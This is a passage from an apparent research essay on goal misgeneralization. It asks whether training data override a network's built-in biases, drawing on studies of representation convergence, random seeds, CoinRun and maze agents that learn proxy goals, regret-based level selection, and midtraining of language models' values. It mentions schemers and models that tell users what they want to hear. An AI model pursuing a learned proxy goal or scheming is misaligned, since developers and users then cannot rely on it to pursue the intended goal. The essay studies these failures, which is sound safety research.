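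The post contains no measurements. Critics replied that architecture obviously matters, since a language model that processed each word without access to the others would do badly however much text it trained on. Betker agreed, and explained in 2024 that the claim was about large networks with the same basic components and that "behavior" meant their typical responses. Betker also described a test in which a transformer and a Mamba model (a newer design) train on the same large collection of text, and another transformer trains on Reddit comments, until all three get the same score on a standard exam. Betker would bet that the first two models' average responses would be nearly identical and the Reddit model's quite different.

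That is plausible, but it supports the data-swamping objection less than the original post did. An agent that wants coins and one that wants to reach the right-hand end also typically behave the same way.

### Fewer assumptions, more images

An older result from computer vision seems to support the stronger claim. Every layer of a convolutional network has built-in assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) tried a vision transformer, which has far fewer such assumptions. It cuts a picture into square patches and treats them like the words of a sentence, so it has to learn from data how the patches fit together.

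When trained on 1.3 million images, the vision transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. When trained on 14 million to 300 million images, they were as accurate or more accurate. After training on 303 million images, the largest transformer correctly labelled 88.55 per cent of a standard test set, compared with 87.54 per cent for a large convolutional network trained on the same images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

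Data did make up for a weaker built-in bias here, but similar accuracy doesn't mean that two networks have learned the same function. If these two never made a mistake on the same image, they would disagree on about 24 per cent of the test set. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) also reports that later researchers found convolutional networks reach similar accuracy with modern training procedures. The gap between the architectures therefore depended partly on the training procedure, which is itself a source of inductive bias.

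### Comparing networks from the inside

Researchers can also compare how networks represent their inputs. When a network processes a picture or a word, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its representation of the input. To compare two networks, researchers can check whether inputs that have similar lists in one also have similar lists in the other. They can't compare the lists number by number, because the hundredth number in one network's list has no particular connection to the hundredth in the other's.

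One common measure uses nearest neighbours. Suppose the two words closest to "dog" are "cat" and "wolf" in one network, and "wolf" and "fox" in the other. The networks share one neighbour out of two, so their overlap for "dog" is a half. For $n$ inputs and $k$ neighbours each, the score is the average overlap:

$$\text{score} = \frac{|A_1 \cap B_1| + |A_2 \cap B_2| + \dots + |A_n \cap B_n|}{nk}$$

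Here $A_i$ is the set of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in the first network, $B_i$ is the same for the second network, and $|A_i \cap B_i|$ is the number of inputs the two sets share. A score of 1 means all the neighbours match. Unrelated networks would score $k/(n-1)$ on average, which is about 0.01 for 1,024 inputs and ten neighbours.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used this measure on 78 vision models with various architectures, training objectives and datasets. The models that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. The researchers also gave language models captions from Wikipedia and vision models the matching pictures. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched a vision model's neighbours among the pictures. Huh and colleagues propose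 that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They name the idea after Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things, because they regard pictures and text as shadows of the same world.

This goes beyond Betker's claim, since the models had different training data. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains why that matters to Huh and colleagues. Models with the same training data might become alike just by learning the quirks of that dataset. Betker's claim, however, is precisely that models learn those quirks, down to which photographs people tend to take.

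### What the similarity scores miss

Some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that bigger networks can get higher similarity scores by chance. Their representations contain more numbers, which raises some scores even for unrelated networks. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and counted only the similarity above what shuffled pairs produced.

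Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One popular measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), takes account of how similar every input is to every other. Its scores correlated at 0.86 with the language models' ability before the correction and at 0.45 afterwards. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. They therefore think that networks converge only on local relationships, meaning which inputs are neighbours.

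*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the description of this convergence as "local". For each network, the researchers joined all the inputs into a single tree, using the shortest links that would connect everything, and checked which links two networks shared. The overlap rose with model capacity, even though the tree spans the whole set of inputs. When they also required the links to have matching lengths, the trend flattened. This suggests that as networks become more capable, they become more similar in which inputs they relate to each other, but much less so in how closely they relate them.

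Other critics question the choice of inputs. Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher who advised three of the hypothesis's four authors, told Quanta Magazine that Wikipedia captions and pictures contain similar information by design, and that people visit art museums because a catalogue isn't enough. Christopher Wolfram, who studies similarity between language models, asked what would happen with a "weirder dataset". Weird inputs are the important ones for predictions about goals.

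Sharing training data makes networks more alike. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small networks with the same architecture and varied how many training examples they had in common. On one set of small photographs, the CKA similarity score (where 1 is a perfect match) rose from about 0.45 with no shared images to about 0.57 with all images shared, so networks trained on identical data still differed considerably.

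The labels had a much larger effect. Li and colleagues made images that each combined a coloured shape with a digit. When one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit, the similarity between them on the same images was close to zero. When both learned to name the shape, the digit and the colour, it was about 0.65. This result is consistent with the data-swamping objection, because its supporters count labels and rewards as data. It also suggests that training two systems on the same large body of text won't make them alike if developers then train them for different purposes.

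Even perfectly matching representations would not show that two systems have the same goal. A version of AlphaZero trained to lose would need many of the same concepts as one trained to win, such as which pieces are under threat. Likewise, on Hubinger's account, a schemer and an honest system need much the same knowledge of the world. The representation hypothesis is therefore good evidence that capable systems will have similar concepts, including concepts of what people want, but both sides in the dispute over goals already tend to expect that.

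### Equal scores, different rules

A more direct test is to compare what networks do in unusual situations. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, on the same examples. Each example had two sentences, and the model had to decide whether the first implied the second. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting parameters of a small final layer that produced the answer.

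On ordinary held-out examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and pairs of models gave the same answer 93.1 per cent of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then used a diagnostic set designed to catch models that rely on crude shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer that the first sentence implies the second whenever every word of the second appears in the first. This usually works, but it fails when the second sentence swaps the subject and the object: "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On these swaps, the models' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent.

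Scores were fairly similar across the runs in five of the diagnostic set's six main categories. They differed widely in the sixth, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer for sentences whose words have been rearranged. So the training data determined much of the models' behavior, but not which of two rules a model would use when the rules conflicted.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work suggesting that the differences among the 100 models were more than superficial. The models that handled rearranged words relatively well and the models that relied on the shortcut occupied separate low-loss regions of parameter space, so training had found two different kinds of solution.

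In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues similarly used random seeds, the numbers that fix a training run's random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. They compared models that differed in such arbitrary choices on "stress tests", which check behaviour that ordinary test sets miss, and found that the results varied in every application they studied.

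They distinguish this from failures that the data encourage. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots. Ink was a good predictor in the training images, so we should expect other networks trained on those images to rely on it too. Retraining with new seeds can therefore reveal behaviour that the data did not determine, but behaviour that is the same in every run may still be wrong.

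### Newer models and more seeds

Pretraining a language model many times is expensive, so most of the evidence comes from small models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new training runs of the Pythia language models, with nine seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Most runs of a given size were similar, but there were outliers. At the largest size, two of the nine new models had sudden jumps in loss during training. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports that the final predictions of these two models were much further from those of the other models, despite the same architecture and data.

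Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed language models of several sizes through training, with five random seeds at each size. They measured the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between two models' next-token predictions. The models first became more alike as they learned how common each word is. They moved sharply apart as they began to use context, even though every model was getting better at predicting text. They then slowly became more alike again. Larger models did so faster, while the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started.

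The models' predictions converged quickly and reliably for common words, but for rare words the trained models disagreed more than they had before training, when they all gave every word roughly the same probability. The trend with size supports the objection, and today's leading models are far larger than these. But the difference between common and rare words is what one would expect if training data determine a prediction only where there are plenty of relevant data.

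Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, used many more seeds on a much simpler problem. They trained 278 small transformers that differed only in their seeds. The models read statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, with each city identified only by a code. To do well, a model had to work out something like a map. The final losses all fell within a 5 per cent band.

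They then fine-tuned every model to calculate angles between lines joining cities. In each training problem, the cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. The typical model solved 89 per cent of new problems of this kind. On problems that mixed the two groups, the models' best scores ranged from 7 to 50 per cent, and only 15 of the 278 models reached 30 per cent. Pretraining loss was a poor predictor of which models would succeed. Two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among those 15.

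The difference came from the models' internal representations. Yang and Park trained two poor models' representations to resemble a good model's, and after fine-tuning, the poor models' scores on mixed problems rose to 27 and 28 per cent. When they instead trained a poor model to copy the good model's *outputs* on the pretraining text, its score stayed at about 7 per cent. The two models' most likely next tokens already matched 81 per cent of the time before this training, and matched slightly more often afterwards. So two models can behave very similarly on ordinary text and still respond differently to the same later training. Yang and Park also improved weak Pythia models by copying representations from stronger ones. These results concern a skill, though, and a goal might vary either more or less between seeds.

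*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) provides some evidence from a larger model, with 35 billion parameters. It reports three runs that fine-tuned the model to reason in Greek and differed only in their seeds. Two of the runs scored 56.2 and 35.6 on logic problems. Formatting may explain some of that gap, because the weaker model left out the requested answer line 41 per cent of the time overall, against 10 per cent for the stronger one. Still, the variation between seeds was larger than the effect of any change the researchers made to the data or training recipe, though three runs give only a rough estimate of that variation.

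All three models reasoned entirely in Greek and at about the same length. Every training example demonstrated both. This result suggests that the seed might matter little if developers could demonstrate the intended goal as consistently in situations where it conflicts with the alternatives.

### How much agreement is enough?

Even a large number of ordinary inputs is a weak test for rare differences between networks. Suppose two networks respond identically to 10,000 randomly chosen prompts. If they differed on a fraction $p$ of all prompts, the chance of finding no difference would be $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. This falls below 5 per cent only when $p$ is above about 0.0003, or one prompt in 3,300. The test therefore can't rule out 300,000 differences in a billion conversations. Ruling out a one-in-a-million difference with the same confidence would take about 3 million prompts without a disagreement.

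A test designed to detect a suspected difference is far more efficient. McCoy and colleagues found such a difference quickly because they already knew which shortcut to look for. But nobody has a complete list of the proxy goals a language model might have learned.

### Data or a shared bias?

Even if networks with many different architectures behaved alike in rare situations, the cause could be a shared bias instead of the data. Huh and colleagues explain convergence partly by the data, arguing that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so more varied training should leave fewer options. But they also appeal to a bias towards simplicity, which should narrow the range of solutions as models grow, as Discover Magazine's *AI Systems Are Converging on the Human Perception of Reality* explains. Mingard and colleagues' measurements suggest that such a bias is real, at least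 in small networks.

Comparing existing models can't easily separate the two explanations, because most large language models are transformers trained with similar algorithms, and many learn from the same copies of the internet. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the effect of a model's details on its representations an open puzzle.

An experiment could separate the influence of the data from that of the prior by using data that fit two goals equally well. In CoinRun, researchers could train several architectures, with many seeds each, on levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end, then test them with the coin elsewhere. They could repeat the training with some levels that reward only getting the coin, and again with some that reward only reaching the end.

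| Training levels | Result when the coin moves | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fit both goals | Every network pursues the same goal | A shared bias |
| Fit both goals | Architectures differ, but runs of the same architecture agree | Each architecture has its own bias |
| Fit both goals | Runs of the same architecture differ | Chance, with no strong bias either way |
| Some favour one goal | Every network pursues the favoured goal, whichever it is | The data decide |

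McCoy and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which McCoy and others trained 100 networks of each of six types on artificial data that fitted two rules. Some types learned the same rule in every run. In other types, some runs strongly favoured one rule and some strongly favoured the other, so those networks clearly didn't all share one strong bias. Hubinger's example of classifiers that consistently sort by colour instead of shape looks more like a shared bias, since the data allowed both.

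The difference between these explanations matters when developers change their methods. If the data determine the goal, a model with a new architecture trained on the same data should pursue the same goal. If networks end up alike because they share a bias, a new architecture or training algorithm might not have that bias, and experience with older models would be a poor guide to the new model's goal.

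### Training on one's own outputs

Betker's observation came from models that learn to imitate a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, and some people argue that this makes different runs less likely to end up alike. A model that happens to try one approach early gets rewarded for it, tries it more often and so produces more training data in which that approach succeeds. A pseudonymous OpenAI employee has said on social media that a new reinforcement learning run gives a model a slightly different personality, even if the dataset is unchanged.

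A standard puzzle in probability shows how this could happen. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball, and you repeatedly draw a ball at random and return it with another of the same colour. After many draws, the share of red balls settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the colours represent two approaches that earn the same reward, a model learning from its own successes is like the urn, and could end up using one approach almost exclusively. A model imitating a fixed dataset split evenly between the two approaches would instead learn to use each half the time, whatever its random seed.

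The urn exaggerates the problem, because many training algorithms respond to whether an attempt did better than expected, not just to whether it succeeded. If one approach earns more reward and the model keeps trying both, separate runs should tend towards the better one. The urn argument is strongest for goals that earn equal reward, which are the ones prior-based arguments are about. Two runs with the same tasks and reward also don't really have the same training data, since each model produces its own.

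## How many distinguishing examples does it take to change a learned goal?

If the prior odds are a million to one against the intended goal, an ideal Bayesian learner needs about four distinguishing episodes that each provide 5 bits of evidence to reach even odds. To test how many a neural network needs, researchers trained agents on simple video games and varied how often the intended goal and a proxy goal called for different behaviour. Some agents met more than ten thousand distinguishing levels and still learned the proxy goal.

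### Moving some of the coins

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, or about 2,000 steps per level. When the coin was always at the right-hand end, the agents generally ran past a coin placed anywhere else. The team then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some share of the training levels. They counted how often each agent died or got stuck, which is a failure of ability, and how often it reached the end of a level without the coin, which suggests the wrong goal. For comparison, they worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would run into it by accident.

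In CoinRun, agents went for the coin far more often when it was placed randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels (2,000 of 100,000), and larger shares helped further. The team tested no share between zero and 2 per cent, so even fewer levels may be enough.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, but varied how far the coin could be from the end instead of how often it moved. Agents that trained with coins spread over the last 20 per cent of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in it. However, the coin's position varied in steps of 10 per cent, so it was probably short of the end in about two-thirds of the training levels. The replication therefore shows that agents can generalise from small displacements, but not that a few examples are enough.

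Small displacements worked less well in a maze game that Langosco and colleagues also tried, where a mouse had to find cheese that was always in a region around the top right-hand corner. The mouse kept heading for the corner unless the region was quite large, possibly because the corner of a small region is always close to the cheese. The mouse then loses little by aiming for the corner, so each level gives only weak evidence against doing so.

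These are early results from small networks, and neither team set out to find the smallest share that works.

### When a proxy is good enough

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) tests much smaller shares of distinguishing examples and proves a theorem about when they can fail. Its main example is another mouse in a maze, where the cheese is usually in the top left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner.

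They call a rule for choosing moves a policy, and they classify each level $\theta$ by what happens to policies that pursue the proxy goal as well as possible:

- A level is *non-distinguishing* if all of these policies are also the best possible for the true goal.
- A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one of them, $\pi$, falls short of the best possible true score by more than $C$.

If $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the policy's average true score in the level, the second condition is

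$$\max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta) > C.$$

A maze is non-distinguishing when the cheese is in the corner and usually distinguishing when it is elsewhere, because the mouse can then go to the corner without touching the cheese. But if walls cut the cheese off, no policy can get the reward, so the maze is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is.

The theorem allows for training that doesn't find the best policy, since it rarely does. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and training stops at a policy whose average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Let $a$ be the share of training levels that are distinguishing. If $a \le \varepsilon$, at least one policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score pursues the proxy goal perfectly in every level.

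The proof is short. A policy that pursues the proxy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 point in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most

$$(1-a)\times 0 + a \times 1 = a \le \varepsilon.$$

For example, if the tolerance is 0.01 and the cheese is away from the corner in one training level in 200, a policy that ignores the cheese loses at most 0.005 points on average, which is within the tolerance. The same policy loses more than 0.9 points on average in deployment if every level there is one where ignoring the cheese lowers the score by more than that.

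The theorem shows only that training *can* end with the proxy goal. Which of the good enough policies training finds depends on inductive bias, which the theorem leaves out. But the theorem's condition doesn't include the number of training episodes, so more levels with the same mix of cheese positions help only if the extra training brings the policy closer to the best possible score. This is a problem for the data-swamping objection, which relies on the quantity of data.

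### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained agents in three worlds of randomly generated mazes:

- **Cheese in the Corner** is the example above.
- **Cheese on a Dish** has the cheese lying on a dish in ordinary levels and apart from it in distinguishing ones. The proxy goal is to reach the dish.
- **Keys and Chests** rewards the mouse for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Ordinary levels have three keys and ten chests, so a mouse that collects every key does nearly as well as possible. Distinguishing levels have ten keys and three chests, so it wastes time on keys it doesn't need.

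The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001 to 10 per cent, with some extra runs at 0 and 100 per cent. Under ordinary training, which draws new levels from a fixed mix, agents learned the proxy goal in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests when the share was below about 10 per cent. In Cheese on a Dish, 1 per cent was enough to prevent this. Below these thresholds, the agents still did well in ordinary levels. In distinguishing levels they were good at reaching the corner or the dish, or at gathering keys, so they had learned to find their way around but with the wrong goal.

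The training settings let us estimate how many distinguishing levels these agents met. Each training cycle used 256 levels for 128 steps each, or 32,768 steps. A run of 200 million steps therefore included about 1.56 million levels, and the 400 million steps in Keys and Chests included about 3.1 million.

| World | Share of distinguishing levels | Training steps | Distinguishing levels met | Goal learned |
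|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | 1% | 200 million | 15,600 | Proxy |
| Cheese in the Corner | 10% | 200 million | 156,000 | Intended |
| Cheese on a Dish | 0.1% | 200 million | 1,560 | Proxy |
| Cheese on a Dish | 1% | 200 million | 15,600 | Intended |
| Keys and Chests | 1% | 400 million | 31,000 | Proxy |
| Keys and Chests | 10% | 400 million | 312,000 | Intended |

These figures are slightly too high, because some of the levels were impossible. In Cheese in the Corner, for instance, walls cut off the cheese in about 7 per cent of the levels meant to be distinguishing.

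Longer training helped in one case. In Cheese on a Dish with a 0.1 per cent share, agents gradually switched to the cheese as training continued beyond 200 million steps towards 1.5 billion. By then they had met about 11,700 distinguishing levels. The extra training helped less as the share fell.

### Why thousands of examples can fail

The network in Cheese in the Corner learned to go to the corner, even though a Bayesian would need to see the mouse reach an empty corner and get nothing only once to conclude that reaching the corner isn't what earns the reward. Even at 5 bits per level, 15,600 levels would supply 78,000 bits of evidence, and a million-to-one prior takes only 20 bits to overcome.

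Part of the explanation is that training rewards an agent for acting well in the situations it meets, not for knowing where reward comes from. Shah and colleagues give the example of a game in which agents earn reward for apples, lose it when monsters catch them, and can pick up shields for protection. One group trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. Picking up a shield never earned reward, so the agents' experience contained enough information to show that shields were only a means to an end. But in longer episodes, these agents kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after all the monsters were gone. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had some experience without monsters, and they didn't make this mistake.

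Gradient training also weighs evidence differently from a Bayesian. If 1 per cent of levels are distinguishing, a batch of 256 contains two or three of them, and the update adds their effects to those of the other 253 or so. A Bayesian would ignore the others, but training strengthens any behaviour that did better than expected, which early in training includes heading for the corner.

Finding the corner empty also doesn't teach the mouse where to go instead. It has to come across the cheese, which happens less often the more consistently it heads for the corner. With the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, an episode without reward causes no update, although a Bayesian would learn a great deal from it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a more sophisticated algorithm that does update when reward is lower than expected, so this can only be part of the reason their agents failed.

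Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, analyse an idealised learner that is closer to reinforcement learning. They extend the free-energy formula, which balances fit against complexity, from prediction to action. In place of loss they use regret, the gap between a policy's score and the best possible score. Each unit of regret divides a policy's weight by $e$, so missing a piece of cheese worth 1 point counts against a policy by at most 1.4 bits. The learner prefers a simple policy with higher regret until the number of episodes reaches a critical value $n^*$, given approximately by

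$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\text{difference in complexity}}{\text{difference in average regret}}.$$

Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of levels, and an agent that ignores it there loses 0.5 points on average. The difference in average regret is then 0.005. If the cheese-seeking policy is more complex by 5, the idealised learner should switch to it after about 9,100 episodes, only 91 of them distinguishing. The learner would switch as late as 1.4 million episodes, near the end of a run of 1.56 million levels, only if the difference in complexity were about 500. So either the cheese goal is far more complex for these networks than the corner goal, or gradient training makes much less use of the evidence than the idealised learner does. Elliott and colleagues say that the exact relationship between gradient training and the idealised learner is still an open problem.

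Their experiment does show that data can replace a proxy goal after the agent has learned it. They used a simplified Cheese in the Corner with no inner walls. In one set of runs, the cheese was in the corner in about a third of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The agent first learned to move up and left to the corner wherever the cheese was, even though most episodes counted against this proxy. It then learned to pass through the cheese on the way if it could, and finally to go straight to the cheese. At each change, regret fell suddenly and the policy's estimated complexity rose, as the theory predicts.

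### Choosing levels by regret

Developers can give rare levels more influence by training on them more often, and they may not need to know what the proxy goal is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used methods that search for levels where the agent has high regret. A mouse that always goes to the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't, so these methods tend to pick out the distinguishing levels.

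In theory, this solves the problem. Imagine an adversary that always picks the levels with the highest regret, and an agent that learns to make this worst-case regret as small as possible. An agent that can see the whole maze could in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within $\varepsilon$ of that, then

$$\text{regret in deployment} \le \text{worst-case regret} \le \varepsilon,$$

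because the adversary could have chosen the deployment levels. The share of distinguishing levels in the original mix no longer matters. The proof does assume that the adversary can produce every kind of level that deployment will bring, and that the rewards in those levels are correct.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that the seemingly simpler method of choosing the levels with the lowest scores fails badly. In Cheese in the Corner, such a method filled about 80 per cent of its collection with mazes where the mouse couldn't reach the cheese. Regret is zero in these mazes, because no mouse could have done better.

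One regret-based method keeps a collection of 4,096 levels. It regularly samples new levels from the original mix, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps the highest-regret levels for training. A more advanced method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the levels it trains on and keeps the altered copies if their regret is high.

In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods produced cheese-seeking agents when 1 per cent of the training levels were distinguishing ones, while ordinary training needed about 10 per cent. When ACCEL had a program that calculated the best possible score for each maze, it succeeded in all three worlds at every share above zero that the researchers tried, down to one in 100,000. At that share, it would have sampled only about 16 distinguishing levels in each of the two cheese worlds. It made many variations of those few examples by moving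 the walls and the mouse's starting point, but never the cheese.

Sixteen is much closer to the Bayesian's four than to 15,600. This suggests that a few levels contained most of the necessary information, and that ordinary training failed because it gave them too little weight.

One of the methods' two main weaknesses was that they couldn't select distinguishing levels they never came across. When the share of distinguishing levels was zero, ACCEL succeeded only if the researchers let it make changes that could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, such as moving the cheese.

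Second, they need a good estimate of the best possible score. Without the special program, the researchers used the highest score the agent had got in that level. This worked badly in Keys and Chests, because an agent that collects too many keys is unlikely to get a high score by luck when there are only three chests. The estimated best score is then mediocre, so the estimated regret is small. ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in this case. The same problem could be severe for a language model doing open-ended work, where nobody knows how good an answer could be.

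### Easily noticed features need less evidence

The threshold also depends on how easily the network can detect each goal. In the main Cheese on a Dish experiments, the network received six copies of the dish's position but only one of the cheese's, which made the dish easier to detect. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave it one copy of each, even ordinary training was fairly reliable with a small share of distinguishing examples. Adding more copies of the dish's position made ordinary training much more likely to produce a dish-seeking agent. The extra copies contained no new information about the maze or the reward. They changed only the network's inductive bias, which changed how much evidence it needed.

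In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in language models. They trained models to classify sentences when a target feature always predicted the right label and a "spurious" feature usually did. They varied the share of counterexamples, sentences that had the spurious feature but not the target one, from zero to 50 per cent.

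They first tested this by training a small network on lists of ten numbers. The spurious feature was whether the list contained a 2. When the target feature was whether the list contained a 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network learned the right rule with counterexamples making up 0.1 per cent of its 200,000 training examples. It did worse when the target feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, which is much harder to detect, and made mistakes even when counterexamples were common.

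They then fine-tuned pretrained language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 pairs of target and spurious features. In one pair, the target feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious one was whether the sentence began with certain words, such as "often". For each pair, they measured how easily a model could extract each feature, based on how quickly and accurately it learned to detect that feature alone. They also recorded the smallest share of counterexamples that gave almost perfect results. The easier the target feature was to extract compared with the spurious one, the fewer counterexamples the models needed. The correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.50 for GPT-2, another early language model. For some pairs in which the target feature was the easier one, models learned the right rule with no counterexamples.

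Lovering and colleagues note that they didn't prove ease of extraction causes the difference, and their experiments concern grammar rather than goals. But the results fit what McCoy and colleagues saw in their BERT models, many of which relied on the word-overlap shortcut even though about 10 per cent of the training examples with such overlap were counterexamples.

### Is 2 per cent a little or a lot?

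These experiments lend considerable support to the data-swamping objection. A developer who suspects that an agent is learning to run to the right can largely fix the problem, including in new levels, by moving the coin in 2,000 of the 100,000 training levels. If a small amount of well-chosen data reliably has this effect, even a strong bias towards a proxy goal may be easy to correct.

But this success, like that of the network that learned to add, depended on a bias against arbitrary exceptions. A few per cent is also a large share compared with what unplanned data might supply. Suppose a developer collects a billion episodes without thinking about proxy goals, and one in a million happens to be distinguishing. That makes 1,000 distinguishing episodes, many times more than the ideal Bayesian would need. But the agents in Cheese on a Dish saw more than 1,000 distinguishing episodes, at a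 share of 0.1 per cent, and still went for the dish after 200 million steps. The share in the developer's data would be a thousand times smaller.

Both readings are reasonable because they concern different ways of getting data. Developers can easily supply a small share of distinguishing examples on purpose if they can recognise or generate the right situations, but they can't count on getting that share just by collecting more data. In the grid worlds, the researchers had chosen the proxy goals themselves and knew exactly which levels would expose them.

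It is also unclear how well these thresholds apply to language models. The agents started with random parameters and had to learn both to recognise cheese and to pursue it from the same levels. A pretrained language model already has a concept of honesty when fine-tuning begins. Going by Lovering and colleagues' results, it might need far fewer examples, but only if honesty is at least as easy for it to pick out as alternatives such as saying what the user wants to hear.

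## Does fine-tuning data decide which values a language model learns?

In fine-tuning, the leanings a language model picked up in pretraining act as a prior. Researchers can change these leanings, so they can test the data-swamping objection directly. They train copies of a model on different background documents, fine-tune all the copies on the same examples, and check whether the copies end up alike. They usually add the documents in midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning.

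The documents are data too, so the experiments test only whether the examples developers write for fine-tuning can override what a model learned earlier.

### Two reasons to like cream cheese

A Model Spec is a document in which a developer describes how a model should behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) wrote two specs with the same preferences about cheese but different reasons for them. In one, the model has these preferences because it values affordable things, and in the other, because it values American things. They generated documents discussing each spec and trained a copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on each set. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical chats that expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie.

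The two copies generalised differently. The first consistently preferred more affordable art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The chats were consistent with both values, just as a coin at the end of every level is consistent with two goals, so the difference came from the leanings the copies had picked up from the documents.

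There is a complication, because documents praising American things might make a model more pro-American without affecting what it learns from chats about cheese. Li and colleagues found a weaker effect in models that had the documents but not the cheese chats. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and isolated the part of the effect that requires both stages. Let $T$ be how strongly a model expresses the value, with subscripts for whether it had the documents ($D$), the cheese chats ($C$), both or neither ($0$). They calculated

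$$(T_{DC} - T_{C}) - (T_{D} - T_{0}).$$

The first bracket is the effect of the documents on models that were also trained on the cheese chats, and the second is their effect on models that weren't. If the documents add the same amount of patriotism in both cases, the brackets are equal and the result is zero.

Of the twelve results from six models and two values, six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed the effect for American values but not for affordability, and Mistral-Nemo showed the reverse. Baines and colleagues trained each version only once and had to reconstruct some of the original materials, so part of this inconsistency may be noise. Still, the cheese experiment now looks less dependable.

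### When the examples contradict the documents

Baines and colleagues got clearer results from a shipping game of their own, in which a model assigns crews to trading runs. The model can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter that ignores price and ranks crews by criteria such as skill and recent work. The researchers trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who either follow the charter or maximise profit. They then fine-tuned every copy on 8,192 examples in which both rules select the same crew.

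When the two rules later required different crews, the model with the charter documents followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and the model with the profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 per cent, with cases where the rules conflicted and the answer went against the documents. The charter model now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46 per cent of the time.

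Baines and colleagues take this as evidence that midtraining is fragile. The result is also close to what the data-swamping objection predicts. The other 8,028 examples fitted both rules, so every example that could distinguish the rules favoured the new one. Those 164 examples overrode a leaning built from 190 million tokens, whereas thousands failed to change some game-playing agents.

The profit model's leaning was harder to reverse, perhaps because choosing the lowest price is simpler than applying a charter with three qualifying tests and four tie-breakers. Ordinary text may also have already given models a leaning towards profit. After training on the 164 examples, the charter model chose the charter's crew less often as that crew's price rose, rather than simply exchanging one rule for the other.

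In another version, 10 per cent of the examples favoured the charter, 10 per cent favoured profit, and the rest fitted both. A Bayesian choosing between only these two rules would end up roughly where it started, but both leanings weakened. A Bayesian that also considered a mixture of the rules might show the same weakening. Another possibility is that fine-tuning erodes what a model learned earlier, whether or not the new examples count against it.

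### Do enough examples close the gap?

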